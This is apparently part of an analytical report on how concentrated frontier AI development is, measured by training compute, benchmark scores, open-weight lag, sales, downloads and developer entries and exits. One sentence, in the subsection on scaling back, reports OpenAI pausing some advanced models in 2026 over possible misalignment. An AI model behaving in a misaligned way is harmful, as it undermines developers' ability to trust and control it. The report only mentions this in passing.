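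The 33 models on Epoch AI's 10²⁵ list come from 12 developers. The list has no release dates, so the table below places each model in the year of its public announcement. The last row counts developers whose largest run with a published estimate is at least a tenth of the largest run by anyone up to that date.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10²⁵, running total | 4 | 21 | 33 |
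| Developers that have ever passed 10²⁵ | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Developers that passed it with a new model that year | 3 | 11 | 6 (half a year) |
| Developers within a tenth of the largest run | at least 3 | at least 12 | 5 |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Inflection had models above the threshold in 2023. Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, ByteDance, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Saudi Aramco joined them in 2024, and Huawei in 2025. Alibaba has no model above the threshold, but training its Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run as of the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning counted 24 models above the threshold at the end of 2024 in an earlier copy of the list, so Epoch AI has probably revised some estimates since.

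By the fixed count, the number of developers quadrupled and then grew slightly. By the relative count, it fell by more than half in six months because of a single model, xAI's Grok 3. Until February 2025, the largest estimated training run was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which raised the relative cut-off ninefold in a day and left only xAI and Google above it. The relative count can fall this way without any developer leaving the field. By May, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had brought it back to five.

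The count of five is also fragile. Three of the developers are only 10 to 40% above the cut-off, and one of them, Meta, qualifies through a model that Epoch AI listed as still in training. If Grok 3 had used 50% more compute than estimated, only xAI and Anthropic would pass.

A rule based on rank avoids this jumpiness. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those that were among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. An April 2025 version used the top five. Because the number of places is constant, the useful figure is how many developers share them. In mid-2025 the ten largest runs with published estimates belonged to six developers. The five largest belonged to four or five, because two models tied for fifth.

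Raising a fixed threshold also removes developers from the count even if their compute has not changed. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose regular reviews of the training compute threshold to keep it effective, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study published by the EU. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would have cut the mid-2025 count from 12 developers to two. With no threshold, the count is much higher. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of the data used to train their general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

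### Variants and notability filters

Developers often train one large base model and then make many versions of it through further training, called post-training. In its forecast, Epoch AI counts only new base runs, so it treats V3 and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3. But its 10²⁵ list includes separate entries for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, although it considers them likely to be built on another frontier model. Guidelines for the EU AI Act treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

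Dropping o1 and o3 leaves 31 models and the same 12 developers. But a rule that also counts companies that modify other developers' models could raise the number of developers by adding many firms that have never trained a large model from scratch.

The notability filter has a larger effect, especially far below the frontier. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10²³ FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and 84 of the notable models had a specific compute estimate. The filter is most likely to exclude small developers, so a count of notable models understates how many developers are behind the leaders. For 2023, Stanford HAI's chart shows 119 notable models, while Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models in its forecast, 44 of them with compute estimates. Later additions to the database probably explain some of that gap.

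The filter also distorts trends. A very expensive model qualifies immediately, but a model that qualifies through 1,000 citations may take years to collect them, so counts for recent years always include too few small models. Stanford HAI's totals fall from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, which a reader could take for a decline in entry. Epoch AI attributed an earlier dip mostly to gaps in data coverage, but said it might be partly real.

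### When a developer stops disclosing

Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Analysts use these figures to calculate training compute, so a developer that withholds them can drop out of a count even while its compute is growing.

Google is close to dropping out of the relative count on the 10²⁵ list. Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate, and all eight belong to OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Google's largest run with an estimate is still Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it is almost exactly a tenth of Grok 4, so any rival's run larger than Grok 4 would push Google out of the count. Yet Google DeepMind had about a quarter of the five developers' compute at the end of 2025. If the speculative figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for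 2026 is right, Google, Meta and OpenAI would all fall below the relative threshold on their published numbers, even though OpenAI might be one of the developers that raised it.

Adding up the list's estimates gives equally strange shares, 39% for xAI and 5% for Google, largely because the list has an estimate for Grok 3 but none for Google's later models. By chips in use at the end of 2024, Google DeepMind had about twice as much compute as xAI.

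To fill such gaps, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimates can prevent false exits, but errors of that size can also create false entries. The method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, which would have put Alibaba above the EU threshold with a model that used about half the estimated amount. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10²⁵ FLOP but can't rule out. A count that relies on benchmark scores partly measures capability, so it isn't independent evidence about compute.

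A developer's chips are better evidence than published training estimates of whether it has dropped below the threshold. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the speculative 2026 figure, would keep about 130,000 H100 chips busy for a month at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed. The smallest of Epoch AI's five developers had about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025. All five could have made runs at least a tenth the size of the largest, but published training estimates would confirm only xAI and Anthropic at that level. Having the chips doesn't prove that a developer made the run, but it makes a sudden exit by Google or OpenAI very unlikely.

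## Capability, revenue and usage as measures of concentration

Developers can keep their training compute secret, but anyone who can use a released model can test it. Benchmarks, which are scored sets of tasks, therefore cover developers that are missing from counts based on published compute. Sales and usage data show which models people pay for and run. Most of this evidence, though not the revenue figures, points to a more crowded field than the compute estimates do.

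### Why benchmark scores give no shares

Each developer has a share of the total number of chips, but capability has no total to divide into shares. If two developers' models do equally well on a test, neither developer has half of a total, and one model can improve without the other getting worse.

Most capability scales also have an arbitrary zero. Suppose two models score 160 and 150. Treating the scores as shares gives 51.6% and 48.4%, and an HHI of 5,005. Subtracting 140 from both scores changes nothing about the models, but it changes the shares to 67% and 33% and raises the HHI to 5,556.

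Gaps quoted as percentages have the same flaw. Chatbot Arena has people vote between two anonymous models' answers and turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Mozilla uses these ratings to compare closed models with *open-weight* ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) reports that the best closed model led by 8.04% in January 2024, 0.5% in August 2024 and 3.3% in March 2026. If the leader's rating is about 1,500, a 3.3% gap is about 50 points, and on the usual formula voters would prefer the closed model about 57% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 2%, even though the votes would be the same.

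Analysts therefore use other measures: the gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models, the number of developers within a set number of months of the leader, and how often the lead changes.

### How close the leading developers are

Stanford HAI's 2026 index has a section titled "Model Performance Converges at the Frontier". The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, also shows that leading models have similar scores. In Epoch AI's data for late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is first with 159.4 and Meta's Muse Spark is tenth with 155.1. This gap of about four points is half of OpenAI's gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. The gap is also small compared with the measurement error, since the interval around GPT-5.5 Pro's score (155.8 to 167.5) includes the scores of seven of the other nine.

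The ten models come from only four developers. OpenAI has five, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have two each, and Meta has one. A developer that releases more versions of its best model also raises the tenth score, so the gap can narrow without any rival catching up.

Counting developers avoids this. The table below is calculated from the same scores. It counts a developer as within a given number of months of the leader if its best model on 28 May 2026 scored at least as high as the best model anyone had released that many months earlier. The counts are minimums because the index leaves out models with too few public results.

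| Lag allowed | Score to match | Developers that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 156.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 2: OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| 6 months | 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 4: also Anthropic, Meta |
| 9 months | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 6: also Moonshot, Alibaba |

The number of frontier developers triples when the allowed lag increases from three months to nine. The count also depends on differences small enough to be ties. Anthropic misses the three-month cut-off by less than half a point, and the Chinese developer Z.ai misses the nine-month cut-off by less than a tenth of a point.

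### Changes of leader

GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months, and that o1, also from OpenAI, had the second-longest lead.

How much competition short leads indicate depends on who takes over. On the point estimates, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, back to OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in December, to Google again with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and back to OpenAI with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. All four changes came within four months and were between the same two companies. Some of the margins were tiny, such as GPT-5.2's 0.3-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro.

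The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a separate index, on which the lead has changed somewhat differently. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 first at the end of April with 60 points, three ahead of the best Google and Anthropic models. By mid-July Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led, with GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, three behind (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 was first in August with 63 points. Anthropic models also led in an autumn snapshot and on 3 December. Snapshots this far apart can miss a brief change of leader, but they suggest that Anthropic was usually ahead in the second half of 2026.

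The scores are not comparable over that period because the index changed. In September, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test that models had saturated, added harder tasks and gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. Because of these changes, Claude Opus 5.5's leading score in the autumn was 58, five points below Claude Opus 5's score in August. Measuring a trend requires scores from a single version of the index.

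### How far behind open-weight models are

An open-weight model matters for concentration because anyone with enough chips can run it, and its developer cannot take it back. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight model is therefore roughly how long only a few companies have a given capability.

Epoch AI estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points.

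The 5% rule favors open models. If Epoch AI had required the open model's own estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would have been six months. Epoch AI gives two other reasons the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best models.

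Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, used a frozen version of an Artificial Analysis index to study models released since May 2024. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, he compared the date each open model's weights became public with the date a public closed model first reached the same score. Most open models were two to six months behind on release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 that lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag measured after release increases by a day every day until a better open model appears.

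The start date also matters. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. The programmer Simon Willison reported that, at that stage, the model scored 55 on the then-current Artificial Analysis index, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and three behind the leader.

Lags also differ by subject. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla used data from the research nonprofit METR to compare models by the length of task they can complete. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested cyber capabilities. Epoch AI also has a cyber index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them with data that developers cannot see in advance.

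| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| HeadTopics on Raschka, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro, fixed general index | 2 months |
| HeadTopics on Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The same model and index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | ECI, 5% rule | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, same period | ECI, stricter rule | 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware on Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
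| Semafor on the UK institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the most reliable, since a developer cannot train for questions it has never seen. In 2026, open models have lagged closed ones by about four to eight months, with no clear trend. The gap widened slightly in Epoch AI's series, whereas Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that Moonshot's July release cut it from six to nine months to three to five. In Mozilla's fit, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in roughly a year, but four-month lags have been the norm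 for too long to put much weight on that extrapolation.

A short lag in months can also hide a sizeable gap in ability. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June 2026 matched the score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2.

### An HHI that fell from 4,558 to 2,086

Sales add up to a total, so they can be used to calculate an HHI. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) calculates one for language model inference. Over three years, the combined share of the top four sellers fell from about 95% to 81%, and OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. DeepSeek's share rose from zero to 13% within 18 months.

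| Quarter | HHI | Effective number of sellers | Du's label | Label under the 2023 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 4,558 | 2.2 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| 2024 Q1 | 3,215 | 3.1 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| 2024 Q3 | 2,650 | 3.8 | Highly concentrated | Highly concentrated |
| 2025 Q1 | 2,290 | 4.4 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |
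| 2026 Q1 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Moderately concentrated | Highly concentrated |

Du takes the label "moderately concentrated" from the 2010 edition of the US Merger Guidelines. Under the lower threshold in the 2023 edition, which was already in force when the paper appeared, the market stayed in the most concentrated category throughout. Du nevertheless concludes that the market is "self-correcting toward competitive equilibrium" and that antitrust action has become less urgent.

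A bigger problem is that it is unclear what the shares measure. Du collected the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to many companies' models, along with Epoch AI's records of model training and 62 historical prices. None of these sources includes sales volumes. Du acknowledges that the shares therefore have to be "proxy-based", but does not name the proxy. It could be revenue, tokens (the small units of text that models process and sellers charge for), web traffic or something else, and each would give a different index.

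The series also largely reflects OpenAI's share. OpenAI's 65% contributes 4,225 of the 4,558 points in early 2023, and its 34% contributes 1,156 of the 2,086 in early 2026. Its contribution fell by 3,069 points, more than the whole index did, while the other companies' combined contribution rose from 333 to 930. The HHI in early 2026 would be about 2,610 if OpenAI's true share were 44% and about 1,810 if it were 24%, with the other shares scaled in proportion.

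A large fall since early 2023 is still believable because OpenAI had few rivals then and has many now. The 204-point fall in the last year of the series is much weaker evidence, since an error of about five percentage points in OpenAI's share would cancel it. More than three quarters of the total fall came before the end of September 2024.

### Hugging Face downloads

The best-documented usage data cover only open models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses the full download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and drops models with fewer than 200 downloads, which leaves 851,000 models and 97.6% of all downloads.

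The concentration of downloads fell and then began to rise again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. The share of developers outside the top twenty then grew from 20% to more than half. In 2021 the HHI was about 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries. (The paper lists these two figures in the opposite order, but the United States had over 60% of downloads, which alone puts the country index above 3,600.) In 2025 the indices rose as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

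One of the two counting rules that shape these results is the *rolling window*, which counts a download only if the model is less than a year old. Longpre and colleagues adopted it because old models collect huge numbers of downloads that nobody uses. For example, the program vLLM automatically downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers test a new version. Without the window, BERT-era models from Google and Meta would keep a large share for years, and the decline of the American incumbents would probably look slower.

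The window also removes models after a year. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model left the count in July 2025 however many people were still running it. A developer that releases nothing for a year drops out of the data altogether. The resulting turnover probably exaggerates how fast newcomers displace older developers.

The other rule concerns who gets credit for downloads of a model adapted from another developer's. A popular upload may be a *quantized* copy, which stores the parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Longpre and colleagues credit such downloads to the original developer in some analyses and to the uploader in others. They credit the uploader in their ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. In that ranking, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other people's models, leads with 16.4%, and DeepSeek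 follows with 9.6%.

The HHI for that ranking, calculated from its ten largest shares, is between 460 and 570. Three repackaging groups account for 24.4% of the downloads. The index would rise to between 1,220 and 1,330 if all of those downloads belonged to DeepSeek, and fall to between 160 and 260 if they belonged to a great many small developers. The groups repackage models from several developers, so the true figure lies between these extremes, but the choice of whom to credit can change the index by a factor of two or more in either direction. Crediting the original developer makes more sense for measuring the concentration of AI development, because converting a file takes very little compute.

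Newer figures suggest that concentration continued to rise. Technically reports that Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than the next eight competitors combined. Between late 2023 and March 2026, about 70% of new models adapted from existing ones started from Qwen. These counts do not use Longpre and colleagues' filters, so the two series are not directly comparable. Interconnects gives an explanation that fits both, which is that the market for open models has far more entrants than the closed one, with its roughly four serious sellers, and so adoption is "brutally concentrated" on a few of them.

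Downloads are a weak proxy for use because one downloaded copy may handle millions of requests or none. Longpre and colleagues recommend using their data to study broad trends and advise against using it to measure exact levels of concentration.

### Tokens, revenue and missing customers

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes, which is closer to actual use. Open-weight models' share of these tokens rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026. In June 2026 the five most-used models were all open-weight, each from a different Chinese developer, and the most-used closed model, Claude Opus 4.7, processed about half as many tokens as the top model. Among companies using the platform, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

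Closed models have a much larger share of revenue than of tokens. Closed providers took 96% of the money that OpenRouter's customers spent on models between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation study reported by Tom's Hardware. If open models processed a third of the tokens in those months, closed models earned about 12 times as much per token. Open models' share of tokens was probably somewhat lower, which would put the ratio nearer eight or ten. Open models lead in tokens but not in requests, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

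Revenue and usage shares could diverge further. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models to handle 95% of business queries eventually. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheap models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If the investor were right, the price gap were the full 50 times, and all queries were equally long, closed developers would handle 5% of queries but still receive 72% of the revenue.

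Adoption surveys do not measure shares. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers who add AI to their software use open models and 71% use closed ones. These figures add up to 150% because half of the developers use both.

OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative of AI users as a whole. Its data excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, and people who use chatbot apps. Longpre and colleagues rejected it as a source partly because its traffic leans towards models that are hard to buy elsewhere. Most Chinese customers are missing too. Epoch AI divides the revenue of China's six leading AI firms into five streams: consumer apps, model access, business and government projects, licence fees, and indirect earnings from cloud services and advertising. OpenRouter can capture only part of one of these. Counting all users would probably raise OpenAI's share,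 because of ChatGPT, and add large Chinese companies whose products are popular in China.

Company revenue covers more of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from AI as those six Chinese firms, or 91% of the eight companies' total. Even if the two earn the same amount, the HHI for the eight is at least 4,150, roughly double Du's latest figure. The list leaves out Google, Microsoft and others, which inflates the index. Adding one more seller with the average revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would reduce the minimum to about 2,940. The market therefore looks more concentrated by revenue than by tokens, and probably more concentrated than it does by Du's unexplained shares.

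### Why output can spread while compute gathers

By the end of 2025, the hyperscalers owned a larger share of the world's AI chips than in early 2024, and the five developers with compute estimates probably used a larger share of the chips in operation than a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, models from many more developers came into wide use. Three mechanisms can explain how these trends occurred together.

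Falling prices are the best-documented problem with using token counts to measure concentration. Du finds that the price of the cheapest tier of models halves about every 1.1 years, though individual prices vary widely around that trend. A small developer can therefore serve many tokens with few chips. Prices of the most expensive models show almost no trend, which suggests that competition is much weaker at the top. A rival can still enter there abruptly, as DeepSeek's R1 did in early 2025 at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's comparable o1. Token counts also exclude the large part of the leaders' compute that goes to research.

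Open weights let companies sell or run a capable model without training one, so the number of providers can grow while the number of developers does not. They also help later developers, who can study and adapt published models.

The third mechanism is *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The new model gains part of what the stronger model learned without repeating all of the training. In late July 2026, shortly after the release of Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling models improperly.

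Comparing the training compute of closed models with that of later open models that scored about the same is one way to test how much compute it takes to match an earlier model. Epoch AI's data allow this comparison for some models because they include both an ECI score and a compute estimate.

| Closed model | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Later open-weight model | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Delay | Compute ratio |
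|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 months | 8 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 months | 86 |

In the two pairs, the followers matched the leaders' earlier scores with an eighth and an eighty-sixth of the training compute. The second figure is less reliable because Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. Two pairs are too few to give a typical ratio, but they show that a developer can stay a few months behind the leaders with far less training compute.

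The figures cannot separate the effect of distillation from the effects of better algorithms, published research and tuning for public benchmarks. The open models' weaker results on private tests suggest that some such tuning took place. If distillation matters a great deal, the followers' training totals understate the compute behind their models, because they omit the compute that the stronger model's developer used. Wide access to capability would then depend on a few developers' large stocks of compute.

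According to 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, finds it surprising that the closed models' lead did not grow from the second half of 2025, given how much more compute their developers have for training and research. The steady lag suggests that extra compute has so far given the leaders a head start of months, though their advantage could be larger in models they have not released.

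Running the best open models also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's files occupy about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists at least 64 AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Most people who use the strongest open models will run them on a cloud company's chips, even though anyone may download them.

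## Which developers entered, merged or withdrew

Developers of general AI models have rarely left the field by shutting down. Several are still in business after a larger firm hired their leading staff, others now build products on models they did not train, and SpaceX rents out much of its computing capacity to competitors of its own AI lab. The number of exits therefore depends heavily on how an analyst defines an exit.

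### Four rules for recording an exit

A legal-entity rule counts a developer for as long as its company exists, and records an exit when the company dissolves or merges into another. Company registers make the rule easy to apply, but a company can exist for years after it stops doing AI research.

An owner rule groups all the developers that one person or company controls, and records an exit when control of a developer passes to someone else. The number of independent owners falls only if the buyer already controls another developer, because otherwise the buyer replaces the previous owner.

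Under a training rule, a developer exits when it stops training its own general models from scratch. The analyst has to choose how long a gap in training counts as stopping, and outsiders seldom know what a company is training until it releases something.

A compute-use rule drops a developer when the chips it uses fall below a cut-off, which the table below sets at 100,000 H100e. Renting that much in 2024 would have cost about $1.7 billion a year at the $1.95 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid, more than nearly every start-up could afford. "Never counted" means the developer almost certainly never reached the cut-off.

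| Date | Event | Legal-entity rule | Owner rule | Training rule | Compute-use rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google merges two labs, Google Brain and DeepMind | No exit | No exit | One exit | One exit, if both labs were above the cut-off |
| March 2024 | Microsoft hires Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff, and licenses its models | No exit | No exit | Exit | Never counted |
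| June 2024 | Amazon hires Adept's leaders and licenses its technology | No exit | No exit | Exit | Never counted |
| August 2024 | Google hires Character.AI's founders and licenses its technology | No exit | No exit | Probably an exit | Never counted |
| Early 2025 | 01.AI, a Chinese developer, reportedly stops training its largest models | No exit | No exit | Exit, unless small models count | Never counted |
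| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | Depends on how the rule treats a successor company | No exit | No exit | No exit |
| May 2026 | SpaceX starts renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic | No exit | No exit | No exit | No exit |
| Mid-2026 | SpaceX buys Cursor, a coding start-up | Depends on the form of the purchase | Exit | Exit if its team stops training separate models | Unknown |
| July 2026 | Amazon reportedly starts phasing out most of its Nova models | No exit | No exit | No exit while it trains others | Unknown |

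The legal-entity rule records no clear exit in the whole table, and the owner rule records only one.

### Companies that stopped training but kept trading

In a *licence-and-hire deal*, a larger firm licenses a developer's technology and hires its leading staff without buying the company. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, dates the first such deal in the table to 19 March 2024, when Microsoft announced that Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, would join it to lead its Copilot products. Amazon's deal with Adept and Google's with Character.AI followed within five months. All three start-ups remained independent companies with products to sell.

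Inflection is the most important of the three for measuring concentration. It passed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, so any running total of developers above the threshold still includes it. The count of developers that passed the threshold with a new model in 2024 also includes Inflection, because the company released one shortly before the deal. An annual count can therefore miss an exit for most of a year.

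The Chinese cases are harder to classify. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, reportedly stopped training its largest models and moved to business products built on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's. Baichuan, another start-up, reportedly narrowed its work to medicine. A rule based on whether a company trains models would keep 01.AI in the count if small models qualify, and Baichuan if a medical model counts as a general one. A count restricted to models near the frontier would exclude both companies, which probably better reflects what happened.

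Alphabet merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, and their training and research continued under one management. Counting compute by owner shows no change, because Alphabet already owned both labs. But if a series had listed the labs separately before the merger and together afterwards, its HHI would have jumped by twice the product of their shares. With hypothetical shares of 15% each, the jump would be 450 points, although no chips would have changed owner. That jump would be an error in an index of potential control, since Alphabet could always have moved chips between the labs, but it would reflect a real fall in the number of teams choosing independently what to train.

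Large companies can also scale back their frontier work without withdrawing. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, points out that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon have said publicly that they are content for others to lead at the frontier. Both companies still kept teams that seemed to be working on frontier models, and Amazon said it was still pursuing one. Neither has published an estimate of the compute these teams use, so outsiders cannot tell whether their share is shrinking.

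Siegler also describes OpenAI pausing development of some advanced models in August 2026 while it worked on possible misalignment. A rule that dropped developers after a few months without a new training run could make the reverse error, recording such a pause as an exit and the resumption as an entry. A twelve-month window would avoid most of these errors but would report real exits up to a year late. The longer window is preferable for a historical series because past figures can be corrected once an exit is clear.

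The owner rule does not account for minority stakes. Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Now Institute argues that cloud companies profit whichever developer succeeds, because developers depend on them for compute. If so, a table of developers' exits covers the wrong layer of the industry. This is a good reason to publish who owns chips alongside who uses them, as Epoch AI does, but a weaker reason to merge developers with their investors. An analyst who assigned OpenAI and Anthropic to Microsoft would also have to assign them to Amazon, and would count the same chips twice.

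### New developers

Entry has also been uneven, with some new developers raising at least $1 billion before releasing a frontier model. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion within a year and was valued at $32 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product, according to Verdict. Thinking Machines Lab, founded in February 2025 by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and by early 2026 had launched one product, a tool for fine-tuning language models. Reflection AI, founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, raised about €1.8 billion in October 2025, according to Clubic's *SpaceX : l’IA « Colossus » au cœur d’un data center géant*. It had not released a frontier model when it signed a lease for SpaceX's chips in June 2026.

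A legal-entity rule counts all three companies as entrants in the year they were founded, while a training rule counts them only when they release a model of their own, which can be two or more years later. Under the legal-entity rule, the count therefore shows a burst of entry by companies that may never produce a frontier model. Under the training rule, it shows no entry while investors commit billions to them. Neither rule is wrong, but a chart that used the first for entrants and the second for leavers would be inconsistent.

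Compute use gives a better idea of an entrant's size. Reflection AI pays SpaceX $150 million a month, while Google pays it $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips. At the same price, $150 million would rent about 18,000 chips, equivalent to about 46,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the compute SpaceX's own lab had at the end of 2025. Adding a developer of that size to the five in Epoch AI's data would lower the group's HHI by only about 30 points.

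These start-ups have also lost leading staff to the companies they hoped to compete with. Verdict reports that Meta tried to buy both Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and that after each refusal a co-founder left for Meta. In January 2026 Thinking Machines Lab lost another co-founder, Luke Metz, to OpenAI, as well as its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. Either purchase would have counted as an exit under the owner rule. The departures don't count under any of the four rules, though a company whose main asset is a small group of researchers may be weaker after losing some of them than after a change of owner in which they stayed.

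Some entrants fit the definition of a developer poorly. Yann LeCun left Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which works on *world models* (models that learn to simulate the physical world from several kinds of input). A list of only language model developers would omit the company, however much compute it used.

### How SpaceX bought xAI and rented chips to its rivals

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, founded in 2023, bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, treats both mergers as transactions between businesses under common control. Musk held 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX and expected to keep about 82% after the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). An owner rule based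 on who ultimately controls a developer therefore records no exit, while one based only on the immediate parent company would record xAI's exit and SpaceX's entry.

The legal-entity rule has a similar problem. SpaceX's filing lists xAI as X.AI Holdings Corp. before the merger and X.AI Holdings LLC after it. Under a strict reading of the rule, one company left and another entered on the same day, although the lab, now called SpaceXAI, kept its models and data centers.

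Three months after the merger, SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic, one of its lab's main competitors. Under agreements signed in May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's first Memphis data center, and part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in the first two months, according to a passage of SpaceX's filing that Willison (2026) reproduced. Either side could end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training Grok 5, its next large model, at Colossus 2 at the time.

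Technical problems may explain why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 in particular. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with latency and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Colossus 1 holds about 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 newer Blackwells, a total of 280,000 H100e. If the report is right, these chips were less useful to SpaceXAI than 280,000 H100e would normally be, and possibly more useful to Anthropic, which already spreads its work across several types of chip.

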